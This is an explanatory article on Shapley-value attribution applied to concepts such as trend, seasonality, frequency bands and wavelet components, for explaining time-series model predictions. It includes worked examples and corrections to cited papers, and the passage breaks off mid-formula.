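# Shapley-value attribution to concepts: explaining model predictions by trend, frequency and other high-level components

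## What does Shapley attribution do, and why can single time points be the wrong unit?

A time series is a sequence of measurements ordered in time, such as a patient's heart signal, the vibration of a bearing or a region's electricity demand. Machine-learning models use such series to make a forecast (tomorrow's demand) or assign a class (healthy or damaged bearing). Many of these models are neural networks with so many weights that nobody can tell from the weights why an input led to a particular output. Attribution methods partly explain a prediction by dividing it among the parts of the input, giving each part a score for how much it raised or lowered the result.

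Shapley attribution uses a rule from game theory to divide a model's prediction among the parts of its input. In 1953 the mathematician Lloyd Shapley worked out how a group might share what it earns together when the amount one member adds depends on who else is already there. Machine learning researchers later applied his rule to models, treating the prediction as the earnings and the parts of the input as the members. These parts are usually single measurements, such as the value of a series at one time point, but they can also be higher-level concepts, such as the trend of a series, its seasonal cycle or its frequency content.

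### Sharing out a payoff

In Shapley's theory, a player is a unit that receives a share. A coalition is any subset of the players, including the empty set and the full set. Each coalition S has a payoff, which is a number v(S). A player's marginal contribution to a coalition is the change in payoff when that player joins.

Suppose a model forecasts electricity demand from two weeks of data, and each week is a player. The forecast is 100 megawatts with neither week, 110 with only the first, 130 with only the second and 160 with both. If the first week joins first, it adds 10 megawatts and the second then adds 50. If the second week joins first, each adds 30. A player's Shapley value is its average marginal contribution over all the orders in which the players could join, which is 20 megawatts for the first week and 40 for the second.

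For m players the general formula is

φᵢ = Σ ( |S|! (m − |S| − 1)! / m! ) · ( v(S ∪ {i}) − v(S) )

where φᵢ is the share of player i, |S| is the number of players in S, and the sum runs over every coalition S that leaves player i out. The fraction counts orders. There are m! orders in all, and the members of S, and only they, come before player i in |S|! (m − |S| − 1)! of them. With three players, a contribution to the empty coalition therefore has weight 1/3, a contribution to either of the other players alone 1/6, and a contribution to the pair 1/3.

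Shapley proved that this is the only rule with all four of the following properties. Efficiency means that the shares add up to the payoff of the full coalition minus that of the empty one. In the example, the shares of 20 and 40 megawatts add up to 60, the difference between 160 and 100. Symmetry means that two players who add the same amount to every coalition receive the same share. The dummy property means that a player who never changes the payoff receives nothing. Additivity means that when two games with the same players are added together, each player's share is the sum of its shares in the two games. For example, if a model's output is the sum of two networks' outputs, each player's score for the model is the sum of its scores for the two networks.

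Because of efficiency, Shapley attribution divides the whole prediction among whatever players the analyst has named, even when they are a poor choice.

### From games to models

SHAP, short for Shapley additive explanations, is the family of methods that applies this rule to machine-learning models. Scott Lundberg and Su-In Lee introduced it in 2017. The input features are the players, and the payoff is the model's output when only some of them are present. A trained network cannot run on half an input, however, so something has to fill the gaps. Jutte, Ahmed and colleagues (2025), in *C-SHAP for time series*, the paper that carries the method over to concepts, write each coalition as a row of ones and zeros. A one keeps the feature's true value, a zero swaps in an uninformative background value, and the model runs on the mixture. Which background to use is a decision with large effects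 of its own. (The formula as they print it lacks the factorial sign after |S|. Read literally, it would give contributions to the empty coalition no weight at all.)

The resulting explanation is itself a very simple model. Zhao, Shi and colleagues (2023), in *Interpretation of Time-Series Deep Models*, a survey, give it as

g(x′) = φ₀ + φ₁x′₁ + … + φₘx′ₘ

where each x′ is one or zero and φ₀ is the output with every feature masked. For the demand forecast this comes to 100 + 20x′₁ + 40x′₂. The sum is right when both weeks are present and when both are absent. With the first week alone it gives 120, although the model's forecast was 110. The two weeks are worth more together than apart, and the Shapley value splits that joint surplus evenly between them, so the scores no longer show that there was one.

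These scores are local, meaning that they explain the prediction for one specific input. *timeXplain* (2020) distinguishes such explanations from global ones, which explain the model as a whole. The usual way to get a global score is to average the absolute values of local scores over many inputs. Without the absolute values, a feature that adds 3 to half of the predictions and subtracts 3 from the rest would score zero, even though it affects every prediction. However, taking absolute values hides whether the feature raises or lowers predictions.

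Computing Shapley values exactly takes many model runs, because m players form 2ᵐ coalitions and each needs at least one run. Five players need at least 32 runs, twenty need about a million, and a series of 100 points, each a player, would need more than 10³⁰. KernelSHAP, also from Lundberg and Lee's paper, therefore runs the model on a sample of coalitions and fits the linear explanation to the outputs by weighted least squares. Zhao and colleagues give the weight of a coalition of k players as (m − 1) / (C(m,k) · k · (m − k)), where C(m,k) is the number of coalitions of that size. With ten players, a coalition of one has weight 0.1 and a coalition of five about 0.0014. The empty and full coalitions have infinite weight, so in practice the fit must match the model exactly on both. The regression returns the exact Shapley values if it uses every coalition. With a sample it returns an estimate,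 and Jutte and colleagues note that a good estimate can still take a lot of computation.

The other way to reduce computation for long series is to use fewer players. TimeSHAP (2021) is designed for recurrent networks, which read a series step by step and carry a memory forward, and it assumes that these networks rely mainly on recent points. Jutte and colleagues write that it merges the oldest points into a single player, and that its assumption may not hold in some applications. Zhao and colleagues describe this pruning somewhat differently, as splitting the sequence into subsequences and computing true Shapley values for each. They say the computation still grows exponentially, but only with the number of time steps left after pruning. WindowSHAP (2023) treats each window of neighbouring points as one player. Dividing a thousand points into ten windows gives 1,024 coalitions, few enough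 to evaluate them all.

### Patterns without a place in time

Windows make the calculation feasible, but each one covers only a single stretch of time, and a trend is visible only across the points of a series taken together. Jutte and colleagues argue that a trend's credit therefore spreads over those points, and that no score for a point or a subsequence can express its importance.

A small calculation shows the spreading. The model in this example measures only trend, fitting a straight line to 100 points by least squares and returning the slope. Its input is a perfectly straight, rising series, and masking a point sets it to the series mean. Because the model is a weighted sum of its inputs, the Shapley value of point t is a fraction (t − 50.5)² / 83,325 of the slope. The first and last points get 2.9 percent each, and the two in the middle get 0.0003 percent each. Ten windows of ten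 points show the same pattern, with 24 percent for each outer window and 0.4 percent for each of the two central windows.

These scores are correct for individual points, because the points at the ends of a line affect its slope the most. But someone who saw only the chart would probably conclude that the model responds to something specific at the start and end of the series, because the chart doesn't show that the model only measures a trend.

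Frequencies raise the same difficulty. Vielhaben, Lapuschkin and colleagues (2023), in *Explainable AI for Time Series via Virtual Inspection Layers*, give the example of a model that classifies a single sine wave by its frequency, where no trough matters more than another. Kechris, Dan and Atienza (2025), in *Time series saliency maps*, built such a model by hand so that they would know how it worked. Its inputs are pure waves, with frequencies around 1 hertz in one class and around 4 hertz in the other. One channel passes only frequencies below 2.5 hertz, another passes only those above, and the average strength of each channel's output determines the class.

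They then explained the model with Integrated Gradients, a different method from SHAP. It follows the straight path from a neutral baseline input to the real one and adds up how sensitive the output is to each feature along the way. Like Shapley values, its scores sum to the difference between the model's outputs for the two inputs. Scoring time points produced a periodic pattern of highlights from which a reader could not guess the mechanism. Scoring frequencies attributed the output to the 1 hertz component for the sample from the first class and to the 4 hertz component for the sample from the second. The model, inputs and attribution principle were the same in both cases, so the difference came from the unit. The test favours frequencies, though, because Kechris and colleagues designed the model around them.

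Vielhaben and colleagues found a similar result with a neural network trained on real recordings. The network classifies speakers as male or female from the raw sound wave of a spoken digit, 8,000 values per recording, and is right 92 percent of the time. They explained its predictions with layer-wise relevance propagation, which passes the output back through the network layer by layer while keeping the total constant. Over time, the relevance was spread almost evenly across the loud part of the recording, so they could not make out the network's strategy. When they propagated the same relevance one step further, into frequencies, it was concentrated at a fundamental tone between 180 and 200 hertz and its harmonics, which is typical of female voices.

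Neither experiment used Shapley values. Schröder, Zamanian and Ahmidi (2023), in *What about the Latent Space?*, included KernelSHAP in a broader test of attribution methods, alongside Integrated Gradients, DeepLift and LIME. They call a property latent when it belongs to the process that generated the series and not to a region of it. To compare latent properties with those tied to a region, they simulated ten classification tasks. In four, the class depended on a shapelet, a short characteristic segment that filled a fifth of the series and appeared at the beginning, in the middle, at the end or at a random place. In the other six, the series were built from sine waves, and the class depended on the dominant wave's frequency, amplitude or phase shift (how far the wave is displaced in time). Each of these three properties had a simple task with one wave and a complex task with ten. All other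 parameters came from the same distributions for both classes.

When the class depended on a latent property, the attribution methods did not produce interpretable results, by eye or by quantitative measures. The accuracies in *What about the Latent Space?* mostly rule out badly trained classifiers as the cause. All six classifiers reached at least 90 percent on the frequency tasks and at least 91 percent on the amplitude tasks, whereas they ranged from 62 to 93 percent on the shapelet tasks, where attribution by time should have the advantage. The exception is phase shift, where two recurrent classifiers scored 52 and 54 percent, close to guessing, so poor explanations of those two are weak evidence against the attribution methods.

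Schröder and colleagues also ran experiments on real vibration data from bearings, with known latent patterns, to show that the problem also occurs outside simulations. They name Integrated Gradients, DeepLift and one attention mechanism as candidates for a redesign that could detect latent properties, but do not include KernelSHAP. They suggest that analysts who already suspect what kind of property matters extract it first and train the model on the extracted features, so that the scores refer to something people can recognise.

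The evidence is thinner for trends than for frequencies. *Post-Hoc Saliency Methods Fail to Capture Latent Feature Importance* (2023), a workshop paper by the same authors, lists the trend alongside the dominant frequency as an example of what attribution misses, but none of the ten simulated tasks depended on a trend. For trends, the support comes from the argument about spreading and from single illustrations. In one from Jutte and colleagues, KernelSHAP spreads credit across the points of a series, while a score for the trend as a whole stands out.

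Attribution over time can also fail for reasons other than latent properties. In *Benchmarking Deep Learning Interpretability in Time Series Predictions*, Ismail, Gunady and colleagues (2020) tested models with more than 95 percent accuracy on synthetic data whose informative part had a specific location. Many combinations of network and attribution method still missed it. In one of the datasets, the methods found the right time steps but could not tell which variables at those steps carried the information. An unclear chart of time points is therefore weak evidence that a model relies on a trend or a frequency, since the attribution method may have failed.

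A more direct check is to remove the suspected property and see what changes. Küsters, Schichtel and colleagues (2020) proposed such a method in *Conceptual Explanations of Neural Network Prediction for Time Series*. They argued that global causes are hard to uncover with heatmaps, which mark the locally relevant parts of an input, and that such causes are rare in images and text but highly relevant in time series. Their method works with any model and lets an expert specify the properties to test. As Vielhaben and colleagues describe it, the analyst applies a chosen filter to the input and measures the effect on classification accuracy. On three datasets, the method identified the causes in the data that led the model to the correct prediction.

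In Vielhaben and colleagues' view, the filter test does not guarantee that the scores sum to the prediction. The drops in accuracy after different filters are separate findings that do not divide up any particular forecast. The efficiency property of Shapley values provides that guarantee, and Shapley's formula does not require a player to be a point in time.

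## How is the Shapley value defined when the players are concepts?

A trend is harder to switch off than a time point because it contributes to every number in the series, not just one. To use concepts as the players, an analyst needs a way to split a series into concepts and, for most models, a way to recombine them into a series the model can run on. C-SHAP, by Jutte and colleagues, adds these two steps and otherwise leaves SHAP unchanged. It follows *Explain Any Concept* (Sun, Ma and colleagues, 2023), which explained image classifiers using automatically extracted image segments as the players.

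Two other methods have confusingly similar names. ConceptSHAP, from *On Completeness-aware Concept-Based Explanations in Deep Neural Networks* (Yeh, Kim and colleagues, 2019), scores how well a set of concepts preserves a network's accuracy and divides that score among the concepts. C-Shapley (the C stands for "connected"), from *L-Shapley and C-Shapley* (Chen, Song and colleagues, 2018), quickly approximates Shapley values for single features such as words.

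### From a series to a set of scores

The model f takes a series y as input. A construction function d turns y into m concepts, d(y) = (c₁, …, cₘ). Jutte and colleagues represent each concept by a component, which is a series as long as y. The trend component, for example, can be a straight line. The analyst draws N background samples from the training data and applies d to each.

To find the payoff of a coalition S, the analyst keeps the components of the concepts in S and replaces all the others with the matching components of a background sample. A function r combines the mixture into a single series, often just by adding the components together, and the model runs on that series. Doing this once with each background sample and averaging the outputs gives the payoff

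v(S) = (1/N) Σⱼ f( r(h₁, …, hₘ) )

where hᵢ is cᵢ if concept i is in S, and the matching component of background sample j if it is not. The scores are the Shapley values of this game, from the same formula as for time points, with concepts as the players.

Anyone who programs the method should use that formula rather than the paper's own. The version that Jutte and colleagues released in April 2026 is missing a factorial, and their first version subtracts the payoffs in the wrong order, which would reverse the sign of every score.

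### A worked example

Suppose a power line can carry 4 megawatts, and a model returns the overload, meaning the amount by which demand in the last hour of a series exceeds that limit. The function d splits demand into a trend, a daily cycle and a residual concept, which is whatever the other two leave over. At the last hour the trend is 3 megawatts, the daily cycle 2 and the residual 1. All background values are 0, and r adds the components. The model therefore returns max(0, sum − 4), and the three concepts form eight coalitions:

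| Concepts present | Sum at the last hour | Payoff |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0 | 0 |
| Trend | 3 | 0 |
| Daily cycle | 2 | 0 |
| Residual | 1 | 0 |
| Trend and daily cycle | 5 | 1 |
| Trend and residual | 4 | 0 |
| Daily cycle and residual | 3 | 0 |
| All three | 6 | 2 |

The trend adds 0 to the empty coalition, 1 to the daily cycle, 0 to the residual and 2 to the pair. These contributions have weights of 1/3, 1/6, 1/6 and 1/3. The daily cycle adds 0 to the empty coalition, 1 to the trend, 0 to the residual and 2 to the pair. The residual adds nothing until both of the others are present, and then it adds 1. The scores are

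- trend: 1/3 · 0 + 1/6 · 1 + 1/6 · 0 + 1/3 · 2 = 5/6
- daily cycle: 1/3 · 0 + 1/6 · 1 + 1/6 · 0 + 1/3 · 2 = 5/6
- residual: 1/3 · 0 + 1/6 · 0 + 1/6 · 0 + 1/3 · 1 = 1/3

and they sum to 2, the predicted overload.

The trend and the daily cycle get equal credit, although the trend is 1.5 times as large, because the line overloads only when both are present. A concept's score measures its effect on the output, which can differ a lot from its size in the series. If the line could carry 5 megawatts, the overload would be 1 and would occur only with all three concepts present, so the residual would get 1/3, the same as the trend.

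Shapley attribution over time points would give the whole 2 megawatts to the last hour, because the model uses only that hour. This is correct but doesn't explain why demand was high then. The concept scores address that question by dividing the same 2 megawatts among the concepts.

Simpler rules give the concepts shares that do not add up to the overload. *A Unifying Framework of Concept-based Explainable AI with Completeness Guarantees* (Kůr, Kukučka and colleagues, 2026) compares three such rules for concepts found inside a network. Insertion adds one concept to the empty input, occlusion removes one from the full input, and gradient-times-input multiplies each concept by the output's sensitivity to it. For the overload, insertion gives every concept 0, occlusion gives 2, 2 and 1, which sum to 5, and gradient-times-input gives 3, 2 and 1, which sum to 6. The Shapley value avoids this problem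 because it averages each concept's contribution over all the orders in which the concepts could join.

### What the scores add up to

Shapley's proof uses only the payoffs of the coalitions, so efficiency, symmetry, the dummy property and additivity all hold for concepts. *groupShapley* (Jullum, Redelmeier and Aas, 2021) makes the same point about groups of features, such as the features that describe a home's location in a house-price model. Unlike concepts, these groups assign each feature to exactly one group. Every point of a time series can contain some trend, some daily cycle and some residual, so sorting the points into groups can't separate those concepts.

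Jutte and colleagues state the properties as Lundberg and Lee (2017) did for SHAP in *A Unified Approach to Interpreting Model Predictions*. Local accuracy is another name for efficiency. Consistency means that if the model changes so that a concept adds at least as much as before to every coalition, its score does not fall. Missingness means that an absent feature gets no credit. In *Local Additive Feature Attribution* (2026), it means that a feature whose value equals its replacement scores zero. In the overload example, the daily cycle would score zero at an hour when it equalled its background value of 0.

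These properties determine a unique set of scores only after the analyst has fixed the payoff, as *Local Additive Feature Attribution* also notes. For concepts, the payoff depends on the model, d, r and the background samples. Two analysts who split the same series differently can therefore get different scores for the trend, even though each set of scores is the only one that satisfies all the Shapley properties for its own payoff.

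By efficiency, the scores sum to the payoff with every concept present minus the payoff with none. When every concept is present, r receives the components of y, and when none is, it receives all the components of a background sample. If r rebuilds each of these series correctly, the total is

φ₁ + … + φₘ = f(y) − (1/N) Σⱼ f(yⱼ)

where yⱼ is background sample j. The scores then divide the difference between this prediction and the model's average prediction for the background samples.

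### When can the series be rebuilt?

For the total to come out this way, recombining a series' own concepts should return the series, so r(d(y)) = y. Jutte and colleagues express this condition by saying that d must be invertible and r must be its inverse.

A suitable r exists exactly when d loses no information, meaning that no two different series have the same concepts. If two did, r would receive the same input for both and could return only one of them. Otherwise, r can return the one series the concepts came from. If d extracts only the mean and the slope, for example, many series share both, so no r could rebuild them all. Adding a residual concept, defined as y minus the other components, solves this because the components then always sum to y.

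The condition does not require that splitting a rebuilt series returns the components that went into it. In general this is impossible, because different components can have the same sum, as 3 + 2 + 1 and 4 + 1 + 1 do. This matters for masked series, where r combines components from different sources. Suppose d defines the trend as a three-point moving average and the residual as the rest. For a series of zeros with a single spike of 3, the trend around the spike is 0, 1, 1, 1, 0. If we mask the residual with zeros, the model receives just this trend. Applying d to it averages the values again and gives a different trend, 1/3, 2/3, 1, 2/3, 1/3. The Shapley properties still hold, but the trend that d finds in a masked series can differ from the trend used to build it.

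Jutte and colleagues leave open whether their condition is necessary. The Shapley formula works without it, but if r does not return y exactly, the scores explain the prediction for the rebuilt series, f(r(d(y))). The total then matches the original prediction only if the model gives the same output for both series.

Kůr and colleagues give an upper limit on the error in a closely related case, where a network's internal activations are turned into concepts and then reconstructed from them. If the rest of the network can enlarge a change by at most a factor L, the outputs from the original and reconstructed activations differ by at most L times the reconstruction error, with both measured as root mean squares over the inputs. The same argument applies to a time series if L describes the whole model, so leaving out a small part of the series changes the total only slightly unless the model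 is very sensitive. The limit can be quite loose. In an image classifier, they found that the actual difference was about a quarter of the limit just before the final layer and about a tenth slightly earlier in the network.

### Models trained on the series and models trained on concepts

So far the model has taken an ordinary series as its input. Jutte and colleagues call this a concept-agnostic model, since whoever trained it did not need to know which concepts the explanation would use. The analyst can explain an existing model without changing it, and can later explain it again with other concepts. They suggest, for example, training a model on wavelet components, which suit engineers, and explaining it to lay users by trend and level. What this variant needs is an r that satisfies the rebuilding condition. (The sentence in their paper that introduces r says "concept-informed" where it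 should say "concept-agnostic".)

A concept-informed model receives each component through a separate input channel. The analyst has to choose d before training, and changing the concepts later means training a new model. The model does not need r, because masked components can go straight into their channels. When every concept is present, the model receives its normal input, so the scores add up correctly whatever d is. The analyst can therefore use concepts that are not enough to rebuild the series, such as statistics describing how strongly each value depends on earlier ones. But if d discards something important, the model never receives it, and its predictions may be worse.

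The two kinds of model can also respond differently to the same concepts. Suppose the trend and the daily cycle are 3 and 2 at the last hour of one series, and 4 and 1 at the last hour of another. A concept-agnostic model that uses only the last hour receives their sum, 5, in both cases and must give the same output. A concept-informed model receives the two values separately, so its outputs can differ. If it returned only the trend, the daily cycle would score zero. Its scores therefore explain only that model and are not evidence about another model trained on the raw series.

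Jutte and colleagues say the concept-informed variant generalizes earlier work that applied SHAP to models trained on components. They also suggest it could improve accuracy, because giving a model the concepts directly may steer it towards useful patterns.

### Linear models

If the model is linear and r adds the components, the Shapley formula reduces to a simple multiplication. Let the model be f(y) = b + Σₜ wₜyₜ, where wₜ is the weight of time point t. Write cᵢₜ for the value of component i at that point and c̄ᵢₜ for its average over the background samples. The payoff of a coalition is then b, plus the weighted sum of cᵢₜ for the concepts that are present, plus the weighted sum of c̄ᵢₜ for those that are masked. When concept i joins, its own values replace its background averages and nothing else changes. Its marginal contribution is the same for every coalition, so the average is also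 the same, and the score is

φᵢ = Σₜ wₜ (cᵢₜ − c̄ᵢₜ)

A concept's score is the model's weights applied to the concept's deviation from its background average. Lundberg and Lee give the corresponding result for single features. They write the baseline as b, which is right only if the inputs average to zero. In general, the baseline is the model's output for the average background series.

Take a model with weights 0.2, 0.3 and 0.5 for three hours. The trend is above its background average by 1, 2 and 3, and the daily cycle differs from its own by 2, −1 and −1. Multiplying each deviation by the weight for its hour gives:

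| | Hour 1 | Hour 2 | Hour 3 | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Trend | 0.2 | 0.6 | 1.5 | 2.3 |
| Daily cycle | 0.4 | −0.3 | −0.5 | −0.4 |
| Total | 0.6 | 0.3 | 1.0 | 1.9 |

The row totals are the scores of the concepts and the column totals are the scores of the hours. For a linear model, the two explanations are sums of the same six numbers, one by row and the other by column. The hours all have positive scores, so the hourly scores don't show that the daily cycle lowered the prediction.

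A concept can score zero even if it makes up a large part of the series. If a model averages demand over whole days, the highs and lows of the daily cycle cancel out, so the cycle scores zero. The same formula applies to the model that returns only the slope of a series, for which the time-point scores were concentrated at the two ends. If d separates the best-fitting straight line from the residual, the residual always has a slope of zero, so the trend gets all the credit.

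Kůr and colleagues prove that insertion, occlusion and gradient-times-input all give the same scores when the output is a weighted sum of the concepts plus a constant, as it is here. These scores are also the Shapley values when they are measured from the background averages.

The simple formula fails if r multiplies components, as it does in the decomposition that Jutte and colleagues designed for readability. Suppose the two concepts are the scale and the shape of a series' swings, and the model just returns the series' last value. At the last time step, the scale is 3, the shape is 2, and both background values are 1. The payoffs are 1 with neither concept, 3 with only the scale, 2 with only the shape and 6 with both. The scale adds 2 when the shape is masked and 4 when it is present, so its score is the average, 3. The shape likewise adds 1 or 3, so its score is 2. Because the model only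 returns the last value, this interaction comes entirely from how the analyst split the series.

### The number of model runs

Jutte and colleagues used up to six concepts and 100 background samples. Six concepts form 2⁶ = 64 coalitions, and each coalition needs one run per background sample, so explaining one prediction takes 6,400 model runs. Each run of a classifier returns an output for every class, so the same runs can be used to explain all the classes. One of their datasets has 1,967 test samples, and explaining all of them takes about 12.6 million runs for each model.

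Each sample in that dataset has 90 time points, which would form 2⁹⁰ coalitions, or about 10²⁷, if each point were a player.

Using fewer background samples further reduces the number of model runs. *Explainable AI to Improve Machine Learning Reliability for Industrial Cyber-Physical Systems* (Jutte and Odyurt, 2026) applied C-SHAP to a model that detects faults in a small computer from its electrical current. With five concepts and 30 background samples, explaining each prediction took 960 model runs.

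Both papers describe their values as exact because they evaluate every coalition instead of sampling coalitions as KernelSHAP does. The payoffs are still averages over randomly chosen background samples, so another draw from the same training data would give slightly different scores.

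## How are trends, seasonal cycles and frequencies extracted from a series?

The analyst has to supply the rules that separate a series' trend from its daily cycle, because the series does not mark the boundary. Together, these rules make up the function d. Most come from forecasting and signal processing, and each leaves part of the series for the next rule or for a residual concept.

### Trends and cycles of a fixed length

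Prophet is a forecasting tool that Sean Taylor and Benjamin Letham published in 2018. It describes a series as a sum,

y(t) = g(t) + s(t) + h(t) + e(t)

where g is growth, s the seasonal cycles, h the effect of holidays and e whatever remains. Jutte and colleagues used Prophet in the first version of their paper and kept the remainder as a concept called "Other". The growth term is usually a line that can change its slope at certain dates. Each seasonal cycle is a sum of waves,

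s(t) = Σ ( aₙ cos(2πnt/P) + bₙ sin(2πnt/P) )

with a period P that the analyst fixes in advance, such as 24 hours or seven days. The nth wave completes n cycles per period, and the fit determines the weights aₙ and bₙ. One wave is enough for a single smooth peak a day. Demand that peaks in the morning and again in the evening needs at least the second wave as well.

These components are easy to understand because days and weeks are familiar, but their main weakness is that their periods are fixed. Suppose a pump runs on a 25-hour cycle, and the analyst fits only a daily cycle to 600 hours of data. In that time the pump completes 24 cycles and a daily wave completes 25, so the two drift out of step and back again, and are uncorrelated over the full 600 hours. The fit therefore gives the daily cycle an amplitude of zero, and the pump's cycle ends up entirely in "Other".

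The growth term can have the opposite problem and capture too much of the variation. If its slope can change often enough, it will closely follow a slow cycle, and a swing that an operator would call seasonal will count as trend.

### Frequency bands

The discrete Fourier transform can be used without specifying a period in advance. It represents a series of N points as a sum of waves that complete 0, 1, 2, ..., up to N/2 cycles over the length of the series, each with its own amplitude and phase. Adding the waves returns the series exactly, so the transform meets the rebuilding condition. The analyst groups neighbouring frequencies into bands and treats each band as a player. To mask a band, the analyst changes its waves, transforms the result back into a series and runs the model on it.

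In 2023, Nico Herwig and Pietro Borghesani applied SHAP in this way to networks that diagnose machine faults from raw vibration signals. Their method scores either frequencies or combinations of frequency and time, according to *CS-SHAP* (Chen, Dong and colleagues, 2025). A damaged bearing gives off a burst of vibration each time a rolling element passes over the damage. The burst rings at one frequency, the carrier, and the bursts repeat at another, the modulation frequency. Two faults can share one of these frequencies and differ in the other, so *CS-SHAP* uses combinations of the two as players to tell such faults apart. It computes the energy at each frequency in a short window that slides along the recording, then applies a Fourier transform to how this energy varies over time. Computing the energy discards the phases, so the method stores them separately and restores them when it rebuilds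 the recording.

Isolating a frequency band by setting all other Fourier components to zero can create artefacts. *FLEXtime* (Brüsch, Wickstrøm and colleagues, 2024) shows this with a one-second recording of a man saying "one". Keeping only the band from 124 to 130 hertz produced artefacts, especially in the first 2,800 of the 8,000 samples. A one-second recording has Fourier components only at whole numbers of hertz, so seven waves remained, each with constant strength from beginning to end. In the intact recording, the other waves cancel these seven wherever the speaker is silent. Without them, oscillations fill the silence. Brüsch and colleagues saw no such artefacts when they used a filter that has softer band edges and computes each point as a weighted sum of nearby points. Artefacts matter for attribution because the model may react to them, and the band then gets credit or blame for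 that reaction.

Brüsch and colleagues compare two methods that remove frequencies in these different ways. FreqMask alters individual Fourier components and fills the gaps with the average strength of neighbouring frequencies. It can only remove frequencies that the transform contains, which for a one-second signal means whole numbers of hertz. FLEXtime uses a filterbank, a set of filters that divide the frequency range into equal bands. They used 32 bands for epilepsy recordings and 256 for sleep recordings. The model receives

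x′ = Σ mₗ · (hₗ ∗ x)

where hₗ ∗ x is the output of filter l, and mₗ runs from 0 (band removed) to 1 (band kept).

Both methods search for values of m that preserve the model's prediction while keeping as little of the signal as possible, so these values are not Shapley values and do not add up to the prediction. On five of six tasks, FLEXtime's top-ranked tenth of frequencies preserved the model's confidence in the true class better than FreqMask's did. Brüsch and colleagues think FLEXtime probably did better because it has fewer values to learn, so the result is not clear evidence about artefacts.

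The outputs of such a filterbank do not add up exactly to the original series. Brüsch and colleagues accept this because they want to keep only a few bands. An analyst who uses the bands as players in Shapley attribution can add a residual concept equal to the difference between the original series and the sum of the bands.

Jutte and colleagues decided against Fourier components for their demonstration because the transform cannot locate a frequency in time, and its components may have no physical meaning if the data are not strictly periodic or if their statistical behaviour changes. When a machine speeds up, for example, a single tone spreads across many frequencies. For rotating machines, *Explainable Anomaly Detection with Neural Networks for Gear Condition Monitoring* (Herwig, Borghesani and colleagues, 2025) remedies this by resampling the vibration signal so that its points are evenly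 spaced by shaft angle instead of time. A gear with 19 teeth then produces its main tone at 19 cycles per turn at any speed. The network takes the strengths of 51 such harmonics as inputs, so SHAP can score each harmonic directly, without rebuilding a signal.

### Wavelets

The discrete wavelet transform keeps some information about time. It passes the series through two filters, one that keeps the slow movements, called the approximation, and one that keeps the fast ones, called the detail. It then splits the approximation again, as many times as the analyst wants.

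Jutte and colleagues write that the repeated split applies to the detail, but the standard transform repeatedly splits the approximation. The error is probably only in their text, because they used PyWavelets, a standard software package whose usual routine also splits the approximation.

The simplest version, the Haar wavelet, replaces each pair of values by its average and keeps the deviations from that average as detail. For a series of four values, two rounds give:

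| | Point 1 | Point 2 | Point 3 | Point 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Series | 6 | 4 | 9 | 5 |
| Fine detail | 1 | −1 | 2 | −2 |
| Coarse detail | −1 | −1 | 1 | 1 |
| Approximation | 6 | 6 | 6 | 6 |

The last three rows add up to the first. The first round gave the approximation 5, 5, 7, 7, which the second round split into the coarse detail and a constant. If the second round had split the fine detail instead, the components would still have added up to the first row, but the rise from 5 to 7 would have stayed in the approximation.

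Each round halves the range of frequencies in the approximation. Jutte and colleagues used three rounds and a smoother wavelet from the Daubechies family. Their activity data have about 30 measurements a second, so the three details cover roughly 7.5 to 15, 3.8 to 7.5 and 1.9 to 3.8 hertz. The final approximation contains all lower frequencies.

The approximation in a wavelet decomposition combines the average level, a straight trend and a slow swing, so a high score does not show which of them mattered. The decomposition can also divide the strength of one oscillation among several components, leaving each with only part of the credit.

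The result also depends on where the series starts. With the Haar wavelet, the series 0, 0, 4, 4 has no fine detail, because the jump falls between two pairs. If the same jump comes one step later, as in 0, 0, 0, 4, half of its height goes into the fine detail. Models often receive overlapping windows from one long recording, so the same event can belong to different concepts in different windows.

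### A decomposition designed for readability

For lay users, Jutte and colleagues added a decomposition to the revised version of their paper that starts from everyday descriptions of a series:

y(t) = trend + bias + scale × (low frequency + variance × high frequency)

The rules follow the formula from left to right, and each one works on what the previous rules have left:

| Concept | Rule | Then |
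|---|---|---|
| Trend | Line with the slope of the best-fitting straight line | Subtract it |
| Bias | Mean of the rest | Subtract it |
| Scale | Largest absolute value of the rest | Divide by it |
| Low frequency | Slow part of the rest, from a wavelet filter | Subtract it |
| Variance | Standard deviation in a sliding window, smoothed and divided by its maximum | Divide by it |
| High frequency | Everything still left | |

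The best-fitting line through the series 1, 4, 3, 6 rises by 1.4 per step, so the trend can be 0, 1.4, 2.8, 4.2. Subtracting the trend leaves 1, 2.6, 0.2, 1.8, whose mean, 1.4, is the bias. Subtracting the bias leaves −0.4, 1.2, −1.2, 0.4. Dividing by the scale, 1.2, gives the shape −1/3, 1, −1, 1/3, which the remaining rules split further.

The bias in this example is 1.4, although the series averages 3.5. Jutte and colleagues define bias as the average level but do not specify where the trend line crosses zero, so anyone who programs the method has to choose. If the line starts at zero, the bias is the fitted level at the start of the series. If it crosses zero in the middle, the bias is the true average, which fits their definition. Subtracting the full fitted line, including its height, would make the bias zero for every series.

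The trend rule works poorly on short windows. A straight line fitted to exactly one cycle of a sine wave falls by 1.9 times the wave's amplitude and accounts for 61 percent of its variance. If the window starts a quarter of a cycle later, the line is flat. Windows in the activity data last three seconds, so "trend" there can easily mean part of a single movement.

Scale has a different weakness because it depends on one point. If a series swings between −1 and 1 but has a single spike of 12, its scale is about 12, and dividing by the scale shrinks the ordinary swings to a twelfth of their size. But separating scale from shape lets an explanation distinguish the strength of a signal's fluctuations from their pattern.

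The low-frequency rule uses the same Daubechies wavelet. It moves every detail coefficient (the weight of one small wavelet) towards zero by a threshold and deletes the coefficients smaller than that. The threshold is

T = σ √(2 log n)

where n is the length of the series and σ stands for the size of the noise. Jutte and colleagues set σ to 1, which gives a threshold of 3.0 for 90 points. This is very high for a series whose largest value is 1 after the scale rule. With their wavelet, no coefficient of the finest detail can exceed about 2.2 on such a series, so the rule deletes all of them. Roughly the faster half of the frequency range therefore always goes to the later concepts, whatever the data look like.

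The variance window is 27 points wide (about 0.9 seconds) in the activity data and 30 points in a dataset on aircraft engines. The rule measures how much the signal varies around each moment, relative to the moment where it varies most. The standard deviation can be zero where the signal is flat, and the division then needs a safeguard.

Jutte and colleagues call the whole procedure heuristic. They chose the order for practical reasons and set the thresholds and window sizes by looking at the results.

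### Signals that jump between levels

Jutte and Odyurt needed different concepts for the electrical current of a small computer, because the current jumps from one level to another as the computer works through a task. They considered empirical mode decomposition, which derives oscillating components from the data, but it cannot represent such jumps. Haar wavelets can, but Jutte and Odyurt doubted that engineers would know what the components meant. They used

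y(t) = levels + peaks + scale × (low frequency + high frequency)

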